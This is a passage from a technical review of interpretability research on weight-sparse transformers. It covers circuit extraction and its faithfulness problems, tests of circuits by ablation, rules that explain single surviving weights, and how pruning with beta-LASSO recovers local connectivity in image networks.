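In the bracket task, the model has to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and with two if it is nested. The circuit, which comes from a different sparse model, has three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them into one value that marks opening brackets.
2. The head gives every token equal attention, so it computes the average of this value over the text so far. It writes the average to a channel that represents how deeply the list is nested.
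3. A head in layer 4 turns this depth into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query, and it has an attention sink, a fixed extra option that absorbs attention when no token matches well. If the depth is high enough, the head's attention moves from the sink to the text, and the head writes a signal for two closing brackets.

The sink makes the switch fairly sharp. If the sink has a score of 5, a token with a score of 2 gets about 5% of the attention shared between them, while a token with a score of 8 gets about 95%.

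An average is a poor substitute for a count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket has a value of 1, all other tokens have a value of 0, and the head signals a nested list when the average exceeds 0.075:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (right) |
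| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and found them in the model. The model closed a flat list with two brackets when a code comment contained unmatched opening brackets, and it closed a nested list with only one when the list was very long. The second failure appeared in the whole model, not just the extracted circuit, and closely tracked the strength of the depth channel.

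Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, which suggests that the mistake is not limited to sparse models, and perhaps that dense models compute an average too. The shared failure is also weaker evidence for the circuit, because small models could find long lists hard for other reasons. The link with the depth channel is stronger evidence, because it connects the mistake to the part of the circuit that should cause it.

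Gao and colleagues describe a simpler circuit than the one the extraction method found. They left out 11 attention channels (single numbers in a head's queries, keys or values) and 48 MLP neurons that seemed redundant, and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked whether the omitted parts were redundant. For example, an attention block in layer 3 also writes to the depth channel and seems only to amplify the signal from layer 2. Removing its contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token. Replacing it with a linear function of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the block's contribution to this channel is mostly, but not entirely, amplification.

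### Tracking a variable's type

In the variable-type task, the code sets a variable called `current` to an empty set or an empty string, and the model later has to choose between `.add` and `+=`.

The token that creates the set or string doesn't contain the variable's name, so an attention head in layer 4 first copies the name onto it. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the token marked with the same name and copies the type from it.

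Gao and colleagues worked out this circuit by inspecting the connections, and they are less certain about it. They call it only partly interpretable because the computation is not cleanly divided among a few units that each have one meaning.

### Reading the model without a task

All three explanations started with a task that someone had already thought of. Someone looking for unexpected behaviour in a model would have no task to prune for. They would have to start at a unit and follow its edges, including those unrelated to the behaviour.

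Gao and colleagues therefore counted every edge that joins the parts they had explained to the rest of the model:

| Circuit | Parts explained | Edges to the rest of the model | Reading it without a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Probably possible |
| Bracket counting | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out | Probably difficult |
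| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

They did not try to trace a circuit without a task, so these are their own judgements. For the string circuit, someone would have to examine 41 edges to find the 9 that matter. This seems manageable, especially compared with a dense model of the same width, where a single neuron has 4,096 edges. For bracket counting, the total is 1,500 edges, and each one leads to another unit with edges of its own.

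In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao argues that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, which connect unrelated concepts only because those concepts share units. Without these weights, someone tracing a circuit should find fewer misleading edges. However, Gao and colleagues still find concepts spread across several nodes in the more complex circuits, so some edges probably still serve more than one purpose.

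### How well the circuits passed the usual tests

An extracted circuit should be able to do the task alone, and the model should do much worse without it. Arora and colleagues, in their work on neurons in dense models, measure the first of these as

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance, averaged over many prompts. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything ablated. Completeness is the same kind of formula applied to the model with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

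Suppose the whole model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90, and the fully ablated model gives it 0.50. If the circuit alone gives it 0.86, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives it 0.54, the circuit's completeness is 0.04/0.40 = 0.1.

Gao and colleagues use losses instead of these scores, and their circuits pass both kinds of test. But they acknowledge that the circuits would not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It requires that a removed node can take any value it had on other text, not just its average, without affecting the task, and that values with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. For example, if a node is supposed to record only that a variable is a string, its value for one string variable should work equally well for another. In early experiments, replacing removed nodes with values from other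 text reduced the circuits' performance much more than fixing them at their averages.

They defend averages by arguing that ablation puts the model into unfamiliar states, which should hurt performance much more often than help it. A circuit that can still do the task is then unlikely to do so by accident. But the extraction method searches for the removals that leave the lowest loss instead of removing nodes at random, so it could find the rare combinations that help.

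They also prefer averages to activation patching, which replaces a node's output with its output on a matching prompt. In the general version of the variable-type task, the variable name varies between pairs of prompts, but both prompts in a pair use the same name and differ only in the variable's type. Patching between them never changes the name, so it would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

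### Drori's replication

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained two-layer models on about two billion tokens of simple English stories. One was dense, and the others had between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights left. Drori used three tasks:

- In the pronoun task, the model has to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" for a female name.
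- In the two-name task, it has to continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", because the pronoun refers to the first name.
- In the punctuation task, it has to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

The main result mostly held up, since the sparse models usually had smaller circuits and those circuits looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether they matched the models they came from.

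One check tested the extraction method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a male name with "is" and one about a female name with "when". The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few for something the model doesn't do. The model probably does distinguish male from female names, so the mask only had to connect that signal to two arbitrary words. Researchers had already found masks that make random networks classify images, so it is not surprising that a mask can do this in a trained model.

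In the real pronoun task, one circuit lacked an important part of the model's computation. In the whole model, one attention head attends mainly to the name. The extracted circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head gave every token equal attention. It still worked because the circuit's value nodes were strongly active on names and hardly active on anything else. If a value is 7 at the name and 0 at six other tokens, equal attention averages them to 7/7 = 1, which still reveals the gender. A person reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend selectively to the name.

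Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit and the whole model, so labels based on the circuit would have been wrong for the whole model. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node recorded the gender of the first name and lowered the score of "him" when that name was female. In the whole model, the node's output at the last token did not depend on the first name, so it could not have had this role. In the punctuation task, a node that separated questions from statements in the circuit did not separate them in the whole model.

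### A circuit that follows the wrong name

The last check has the clearest consequences for prediction. Drori extracted circuits for the two-name task using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On these prompts, picking the pronoun that matches the first name gives the same answer as picking the one that doesn't match the second. The two rules give different answers when the names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

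The whole model was right on 89% of prompts with opposite genders and 81% of prompts with the same gender. If it had used only the second rule, it would have been wrong on nearly all the same-gender prompts.

Drori ran the extraction 100 times with different random starting masks and orders of training prompts, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender. These circuits implemented the second rule, although the model must have been using something closer to the first.

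Someone who studied one of these circuits would confidently predict the wrong behaviour on same-gender prompts. The circuit would still score well on the usual faithfulness test, because that test normally uses the same kind of prompts that were used to extract the circuit. Even a circuit that is global rather than dependent on a single example, as Gao and colleagues describe theirs, can fail on prompts just outside the set it covers.

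Drori's results are less of a concern for the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues, who used it to correctly predict how the whole model behaves on unusual lists and comments. But they report such predictions for only one of their 20 tasks, so this success doesn't show that their other circuits match the model.

### How normalisation can help a circuit cheat

A few nodes can do so much partly because transformers rescale their activations. Before each block and before the final output, a normalisation step divides the residual channels by their typical size. This keeps signals in a manageable range, but it can also amplify a small circuit's output.

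Drori found that pruning makes the activations smaller just before the final normalisation. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, so the remaining signal becomes stronger. Suppose the full model's activations have a typical size of 10, and the circuit's nodes contribute 0.5 towards the right answer. Normalisation reduces this to 0.5/10 = 0.05, one small contribution among many. If pruning reduces the typical size to 1, the same contribution is 0.5 after normalisation, which may be enough to determine the answer on its own.

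To prevent this, Drori ran the pruned model with the divisors recorded from the whole model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so the amplification had accounted for a substantial part of the smaller circuits' performance.

On same-gender prompts, the fix made the circuits more accurate for the model with 3,072 residual channels but less accurate for the one with 1,024. Drori tuned the extraction settings only once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice might explain the difference. Even so, preventing the amplification doesn't reliably produce a faithful circuit.

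The models of Gao and colleagues also have a normalisation step, and their extraction method rescales the final scores. This may let a circuit with only a small part of the model's evidence produce outputs as confident as the whole model's. The effect on their circuit sizes is unknown.

### Zeros or averages

Some of the problems may not apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori didn't use quite the same method. The biggest difference is that Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values, because this usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss.

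Zero can be an unusual value for a node. If a node's output always lies between 2.9 and 3.1, setting it to zero removes a constant that later parts of the model depend on, while setting it to its average of 3 keeps that constant. Zeros therefore give the extraction method more ways to change the model's behaviour, which could produce the new roles and missing attention patterns that Drori found. Drori agrees that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

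Someone who replied to Drori's post was surprised by this, having generally found that averages give smaller circuits. Whether averages or zeros give smaller circuits may depend on the model, so the disagreement doesn't settle how much of the problem comes from using zeros.

More generally, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* points out that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Replacing activations with their averages over prompts that all require a name preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Zeros remove this information, so the circuit also has to determine that a name is needed. Gao and colleagues take their averages from general code, which should also remove most task-specific information and makes the two methods more similar in this respect than they seem.

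Averages also don't rule out the wrong rule in the two-name task. Both rules fit every prompt that Drori used for extraction, so a penalty on size will favour whichever uses fewer nodes. Adding same-gender prompts would separate them, but someone would have to think of the difference in advance.

Drori blames the extraction method, not sparse training, and says that the results are little evidence of whether sparse training is worthwhile. Later work has studied single weights in models that Drori trained, instead of extracted circuits. However, the main evidence that sparse models are easier to interpret is that their circuits are about 16 times smaller, and this comparison depends on the extraction method. Drori suggests repeating it with a method that produces faithful circuits.

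This first requires a good measure of faithfulness. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rises when each one is removed, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on almost every input and had no clear meaning. They may only keep the model's activations in their normal range, in which case leaving them out of an explanation might be acceptable.

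### Random and adversarial ablation

Another reply to Drori's post proposes removing different combinations of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of always removing all of them. In a model with many nodes, one can almost always find a set whose removal happens to give the right answer because the effects of the removed nodes cancel.

Suppose the circuit contributes +1 towards the right answer, node A contributes +3, and node B contributes −3, so the whole model's total is +1. Removing A and B together leaves the total at +1, so neither seems to matter. Removing only A changes the total to −2 and reverses the answer. Both nodes therefore matter, and a circuit without them is incomplete.

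If $K$ is the set of nodes in the circuit, the usual test compares the whole model with a model that has only $K$. The stricter test requires the difference $D$ to stay small for every set $S$ that includes $K$:

$$\max_{S \supseteq K} \; D\big(\text{whole model},\ \text{model with only } S\big)$$

With 100 nodes outside the circuit, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, too many to test them all. One can test random sets or use gradient ascent to search for the set with the largest difference. According to the reply, testing sets this way also removes the need to freeze the normalisation step, presumably because a circuit that relies on amplification fails when some of the other nodes are still active.

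Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a dense model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple components, about 10,000 of which are in use, and trained a second network to predict which ones the model needs for each token. On average, it needs about 205. They then removed the components predicted to be unnecessary, wholly or partly, in random and adversarial combinations, and penalised any change in the model's predictions.

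With random combinations, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary did much more damage when it had more steps to search. This table gives the difference between the predictions of the original and ablated models, measured by KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical:

| Adversary's search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |
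| All weight matrices set to zero, for comparison | 67.2 |

The components therefore survive a short adversarial search but not a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think explanations should be completely robust, because a strong enough adversary can break even a faithful one by combining many small, meaningless effects. To limit this, they make the adversary use one combination for a whole batch of text rather than a new one for each passage. This makes the test fairer, but it is still unclear how many search steps a good circuit should survive.

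Adversarial ablation might also miss Drori's wrong rule. When the names have opposite genders, the nodes that follow the first name and those that follow the second support the same pronoun. Restoring some of the first group might therefore do little harm, and the circuit could pass, so one would still have to test it on other prompts.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for inputs on which a circuit differs most from the whole model. They tested three published circuits from dense models. Two of these, one for identifying a name and one for completing code documentation, failed to match the model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. Unfaithful circuits therefore also occur in dense models and without trained masks.

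No published study seems to have applied random or adversarial ablation to the circuits of weight-sparse language models. Newer work on sparse activations also uses the simpler test. In October 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reported an 11-neuron circuit for one prompt, with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, both measured by setting neurons to zero together.

### Whether two extractions find the same circuit

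*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) is the most detailed later study of circuit extraction in weight-sparse models. It examines how to tell whether two circuits are the same. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Some models were dense, and in the others 25% to 90% of the weights were zero. The rules of each proof were known in advance, while the names and irrelevant assumptions varied.

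They compared the ten most used attention heads in the circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either, so two sets of ten with eight in common score 8/12 = 0.67. The average overlap was 0.67 on problems that both models solved, which suggests the models work in much the same way.

But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties in a fixed order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. Groups of connections had an overlap of 0.16, about the same as random groups chosen according to their scores. So there was little sign that the dense and sparse models used the same parts. The models could still follow the same steps with different units, which this comparison wouldn't detect.

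Repeated extraction from a single model looked much more consistent, with an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections. But at 75% sparsity, random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so an overlap of 0.8 is weak evidence of consistency. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers always report a random baseline and how they break ties.

Their interventions gave better evidence that a circuit can correspond to something the model does. Some proofs used a single rule, such as combining two facts, and others combined several rules. In the sparse model, Sheng and Fu removed the nodes that were in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. These nodes therefore help to combine rules but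 are hardly needed to apply them one at a time. However, when Sheng and Fu compared smaller sets of these nodes with similar nodes from the rest of the circuit, the difference depended on the task, so the circuit's boundaries didn't always separate the two functions cleanly.

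## Explaining single surviving weights

Circuits explain only the weights that serve a chosen task. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead take one nonzero weight at a time and ask when it matters, across all the kinds of text the model learned from. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, quote an early statement of the goal, which was to write a short program that correctly predicts when a weight matters.

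### From a deleted weight to a rule

Even a small sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, too many for a person to inspect, so a language model does the describing. For each weight, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of text twice, once intact and once with the weight set to zero.
2. At each position in the text, measure how much the prediction of the next token changed, using KL divergence.
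3. Select the most affected positions, which together account for 90% of the total change.
4. Show these positions to a language model, with eight tokens of context on either side, and ask for a short Python function that returns "true" at such positions. This function is the rule.
5. Collect 100 candidate rules, score each one, and keep the best.
6. Score that rule again on text that played no part in writing or choosing it.

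In Gao and colleagues' model of Python code, the rule "the current token is `import` or `from`" accounted for nearly all of one weight's effect on the loss.

### Recovery, inverse and coverage

To score a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim delete the weight everywhere and then restore it only at some positions. Let $\ell_0$ be the loss of the intact model and $\ell_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight deleted everywhere. Let $\ell_f$ be the loss when the weight is present only where the rule $f$ holds, and $\ell_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is present only where the rule does not hold. Then

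$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\ell_f - \ell_0}{\ell_\varnothing - \ell_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\ell_{\neg f} - \ell_0}{\ell_\varnothing - \ell_0}$$

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight is active only in the places the rule specifies. Inverse is the share that returns when the weight is active only in the other places. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and it must be at least 0.75.

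Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.000, and deleting the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule holds gives a loss of 2.002, recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold gives 2.009, inverse is 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.8) and 1 − inverse (0.9), so the weight passes with a score of 0.8.

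A rule that is always true would get a perfect score while explaining nothing, so each rule must hold at one or more positions but at no more than half of them. This coverage limit also caps the expected score of a random rule at 0.5. For example, a rule that holds at a random 40% of positions should recover about 40% of the effect and leave about 60% for the other positions, which gives a score of 0.4.

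This limit provides most of the protection against vague rules, because the inverse adds little information beyond the recovery. If the weight's effects at different positions add up, the other positions recover whatever the rule's positions don't, so the two numbers sum to 1. The sums are close to 1 in the examples the paper prints, such as 0.96 and 0.10, or 0.79 and 0.19. But the limit is loose, since a rule that holds at 45% of positions can pass even though it does little to narrow down when the weight matters.

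### Weights that help in one place and harm in another

The procedure writes rules from changes in the model's predictions but scores them by changes in its loss, and the two don't always match. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call the first a weight's effectiveness and the second its helpfulness. They studied a dense one-layer language model, which they rewrote as about 331 million "virtual" weights, each a direct connection between two readable things, such as an input token and an output token. A typical virtual weight helped on some tokens and hurt on others. Telling whether it helped on average took so much data that they used a billion tokens for each estimate.

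Raw weights in sparse models may behave better than this, but if they also have mixed effects, the scoring can rank an incomplete rule above a complete one. Suppose a weight lowers the average loss by 0.003 through one group of positions and raises it by 0.001 through another, for a net benefit of 0.002. A rule that covers both groups has a recovery and score of 1. A rule that covers only the first restores the benefit without the harm, so its recovery and score are both 1.5, and the procedure would choose it.

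Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat a recovery above 1 as numerically unreliable and attribute it to weights with very small effects. But one of the strongest rules in their case studies has a recovery of 1.22, for a weight that responds to the word "as".

### How many weights pass

They tested four models. One is Gao and colleagues' code model, with about 99% of its weights at zero. Two are story models from Drori with the same architecture, one with about 98% of its weights at zero and one dense. The fourth is Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model with 70 million parameters.

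For each model, they cut a body of text into 12 slices. The language model wrote its rules from the first slice. A simple test used a second, unseen slice, and the strict test used the other ten. A weight passed the strict test only if its rule's average score over the ten slices was at least 0.75 and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Same text the rule came from | One unseen slice | Ten unseen slices (strict) |
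|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the sampled nonzero weights. The strict column is the reliable one, because choosing the best of 100 rules favours those that do well by chance, and a single slice can also give a good result by chance.

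Two abstracts for the same work give other figures. The workshop abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates for one unseen slice, which are 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The full paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, and the upper end of that range is about twice the highest strict rate. The range matches no column of the paper's results, and the text does not derive it. It may be left over from an earlier version or come from another way of counting.

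The paper also states that stricter testing widens the gap between sparse and dense models, which is true of the ratio but not of the difference in percentage points. The rate for Drori's sparse model goes from about twice the dense model's on one slice to more than six times under the strict test, while the difference stays nearly constant at 8.2, 8.2 and 8.1 points across the three columns. The strict test lowered both rates by about the same amount, which was most of the dense model's rate. The 8-point gap is still far larger than the sampling error of about 1 point for each model.

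Scores in the sparse models were also more stable. Some of the variation in scores among a model's weights reflects real differences between the weights, and some depends on which slice of text they were tested on. In the sparse models, around 85 to 90% of the variation persisted from slice to slice, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

### Why dense weights do badly

Part of the difference is that deleting one of the few connections left in a sparse model can noticeably change the loss, whereas a dense model spreads the same computation over many weights. When the effect of a deletion is barely measurable, recovery and inverse are ratios of tiny numbers, and no rule will score well consistently. A low rate in a dense model could therefore mean that its weights have no simple role, or only that the effect of each weight is too small to detect.

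Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim partly answer this by comparing weights with similar effects on the loss. The sparse models still did better within every range. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose deletion changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strict test. But the dense models had hardly any weights in that range, and the sample from Pythia-70m had none, so there is little to compare there.

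A low rate also doesn't mean that a dense model has no interpretable parts. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of dense models into learned components because the obvious units, such as neurons and attention heads, don't always correspond to one interpretable computation. A single entry in a weight matrix is even less likely to correspond to one.

### One matched pair, and most weights unexplained

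The only fair comparison between sparse and dense models is between Drori's two. The code model has the highest rate but no dense counterpart in the study, and code may suit the method because Python's fixed keywords and punctuation are easy to pick out with a rule about tokens. Even Drori's two models have the same architecture but not the same performance, so the comparison doesn't show how a dense model with the same loss as the sparse one would score.

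The sampled weights all came from MLP blocks, so the rates don't cover attention weights, though the paper illustrates one that seems interpretable. All three circuits that Gao and colleagues traced depend on attention.

The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the test with four different rule writers, the share of weights that passed varied by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger rule writers produced higher shares. The four tested models stayed in the same order regardless of the rule writer. The conclusion that sparse models have higher rates than dense ones is therefore much safer than any particular percentage. A better rule writer might raise all the rates.

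They conclude that, counting the zeros, the great majority of parameters in these sparse models have an explanation. This is true but almost uninformative, because nearly all of the explained parameters are zeros. If 1,000 of 100,000 weights were nonzero, the strict rate for the code model would mean that 150 of those 1,000 had a rule that works. Adding the 99,000 zeros would bring the total "explained" to 99.15%, while 850 of the 1,000 nonzero weights remained unexplained.

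Some of these failures probably come from the form of the rules. Most rules only check whether the current token is in a list, and even the longer ones rarely use more than two or three neighbouring tokens. They can't depend on whether a word refers to a person, or on something that began a paragraph earlier. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. When the rule for this weight could use only the current token, the best score was −0.98, which means roughly that the rule picked out positions where the weight worked against its overall effect. When the rule could look back eight tokens, the score was 0.83. The true share of weights with a simple description could therefore be well above 15%, though nobody has measured how far above.

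### Inside a neuron

Rules for single weights can give detail that a label for the whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguish single digits, two-digit numbers and three-digit numbers, among other cases, so the label "detects digits" summarizes several narrower functions.

The most detailed example is a neuron in Drori's sparse model. Its output is highest on words such as "announced" and "whispered", so a person would label it a detector of speech verbs. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects:

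| Type of input weight | Number |
|---|---|
| Raises the neuron on speech verbs ("said", "shouted") | 6 |
| Lowers it on mental verbs ("thought", "believed") | 3 |
| Lowers it on "would" and "could" | 1 |
| Responds to commas and full stops between clauses | 7 |
| Responds to specific words or phrases, such as "as" | 3 |

The weights that lower the neuron's output are interesting because they show that "thought" and "believed" suppress it, even though they occur in sentences similar to those containing the words that activate it. Looking only at the activating words would not reveal this.

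This is a selected example, and it is less complete than it looks in the table. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure, so more than three quarters of the neuron's inputs have no explanation. Some of the 20 also fail the test. For example, the weight for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, but it remains in the table because its rule fits the pattern of its neighbours.

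Deleting weights one at a time can also miss redundancy. If two weights serve the same function, deleting either may have little effect because the other remains, so both can look unimportant even though deleting both would harm the model.

### When a weight matters and what it does

A rule describes the inputs on which a weight has an effect, but not what the effect is. For example, two weights might both matter only inside quoted strings, where one makes a closing quotation mark more likely and the other makes it less likely. These weights could have the same rule and equally good scores.

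Understanding what a weight does also requires knowing what signal it carries and what the receiving unit does with it. This is harder in the code model because, according to Lin and colleagues, a unit's positive and negative outputs both carry meaning. One neuron's output is most positive on the keyword `for` and most negative on the built-in function `sorted`, so a weight leading out of it pushes its target in one direction after `for` and in the other after `sorted`. A rule that listed both words could be perfectly accurate without showing that they have opposite effects.

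A rule is still useful for predicting what the model will do. It identifies where removing or editing a weight would have consequences, even in text the rule writer has not seen. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this only on unseen text of the same kind, so the rules might not hold on unusual inputs, where a prediction would be most valuable.

A rule can also correctly describe when a weight acts even if the weight has no useful function. In Turner and colleagues' model, the largest virtual weight leading directly from the token "IN" to an output token makes "utions" more likely to come next. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it acts. They call this an interference weight, the kind that Gao argues weight sparsity can rule out. The rule "the current token is IN" would describe exactly when the weight acts, but there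 would be no purpose for a reader to find.

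## What an architecture fixed in advance provides

The designer of a convolutional network decides before training which connections exist, whereas in a fully connected network the useful ones have to be learned from the training data. Learning the structure this way can lower accuracy and require more data and computation. It also means nobody knows beforehand what each part of the network will do.

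In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) removed components of the convolution to measure how much accuracy on photographs was lost without them, then tried to recover that accuracy with a pruning rule.

### The two choices in a convolution

A convolution combines local connectivity (each unit connects only to a small patch of the input) with weight sharing (the same weights are used at every position). Neyshabur separated the two by building three versions of the same design. The convolutional version has both, the locally connected version keeps local connectivity but gives every position its own weights, and the fully connected version has neither.

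A convolutional layer needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one. If the first layer applies one detector to 3 by 3 patches at all 1,024 positions of a 32 by 32 colour image, the convolutional version needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The locally connected version needs 27 × 1,024 = 27,648. The fully connected version needs 3,145,728, because each of the 1,024 units connects to all 3,072 inputs. Local connectivity therefore removes 99% of the weights, and sharing divides the remainder by 1,024.

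Neyshabur used a deep design with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with a single convolutional layer, each followed by two fully connected layers. Both were sized so that the fully connected version had about 256 million weights. These are the results on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Version | Deep: weights | Deep: accuracy | Shallow: weights | Shallow: accuracy |
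|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 256 million | 63.62% | 256 million | 78.63% |
| Locally connected | 3.42 million | 86.07% | 147 million | 85.86% |
| Convolutional | 1.45 million | 89.79% | 138 million | 87.05% |

Local connectivity raised accuracy by 22.5 percentage points in the deep design and 7.2 in the shallow one. Weight sharing added another 3.7 and 1.2 points. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the shallow network did slightly better without weight sharing. Most of the benefit of a convolution on these images therefore comes from removing connections, which pruning can do.

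### Learning local connections with β-LASSO

Neyshabur's pruning rule, β-LASSO, is an L1 penalty with an aggressive cut-off. At each update, it changes every weight $\theta$ as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on the training data.
2. Add the pull of the L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ for a positive weight and $-\lambda$ for a negative one.
3. Take a step with learning rate $\eta$, so that $\theta$ becomes $\theta - \eta\,(g + \lambda\,\text{sign}(\theta))$.
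4. Set the weight to zero if its absolute value is now below $\beta\lambda$.

With $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.00001$ and $\beta = 50$, all values Neyshabur tried, the cut-off is 0.0005 and the penalty shrinks a weight by 0.000001 per update. A weight of 0.001 that makes no difference to the task reaches the cut-off in 500 updates and then drops to zero. It can return only if a single update moves it by at least 0.0005, which requires a gradient of at least 0.005. Returning becomes harder as the learning rate falls during training, and at a rate of 0.01 it requires a gradient of at least 0.05.

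Neyshabur applied the rule to the shallow fully connected network:

| Training method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 78.63% |
| L1 penalty without a cut-off (β = 0) | 82.45% |
| β-LASSO, β = 1 | 82.52% |
| β-LASSO, β = 50 | 85.19% |

β-LASSO's best result is within 0.7 points of the locally connected version, so it recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy gain from local connectivity in this design. On SVHN it slightly exceeded the locally connected network, with 94.07% against 93.98%. On CIFAR-100 it fell further short, with 59.56% against 62.03%.

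The network's connections also became local. Ordinary training left first-layer units with dense weights, although neighbouring weights had similar values. With β-LASSO, each unit kept a sparse set of connections within one neighbourhood, as it did under iterative magnitude pruning. Many units skipped pixels inside their neighbourhood. Neyshabur explains this by noting that adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information, so a unit gets more information from pixels that are slightly apart.

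This network still relied partly on human knowledge of images. Its layer widths, including a very wide first layer, came from the convolutional design. Another fully connected network with the same number of layers and weights, but two equally wide hidden layers, reached only 75.12% accuracy with ordinary training. Neyshabur also tuned the penalty separately for the layer that corresponds to the convolution, and found that a stronger penalty there improved accuracy. Even with these choices, the result was 4.6 points below the deep convolutional network.

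### Why pruning leaves the weights untied

A locally connected network is a fully connected one with most weights set to zero, so pruning can in principle produce it. A convolutional network also requires corresponding weights at different positions to be equal, and pruning alone can't make the surviving weights equal because it only sets weights to zero.

In a convolutional network, the gradient of a shared weight sums the contributions from all positions, so an edge in the top left corner of one photograph helps train the detector for every position. In a pruned fully connected network, a detector in the bottom right corner learns only from edges that appear there. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015) estimate in *How Far Can We Go Without Convolution* that sharing multiplies the effective number of training examples per weight by several thousand in the lower layers.

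Sharing weights across positions also makes a network easier to explain, because someone who understands a convolutional detector at one position understands it at every position. In a pruned network, the copies of a detector have different weights, so a reader has to find each one and check whether it does the same thing.

Neyshabur left weight sharing out of the method for a theoretical reason. The argument uses a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data:

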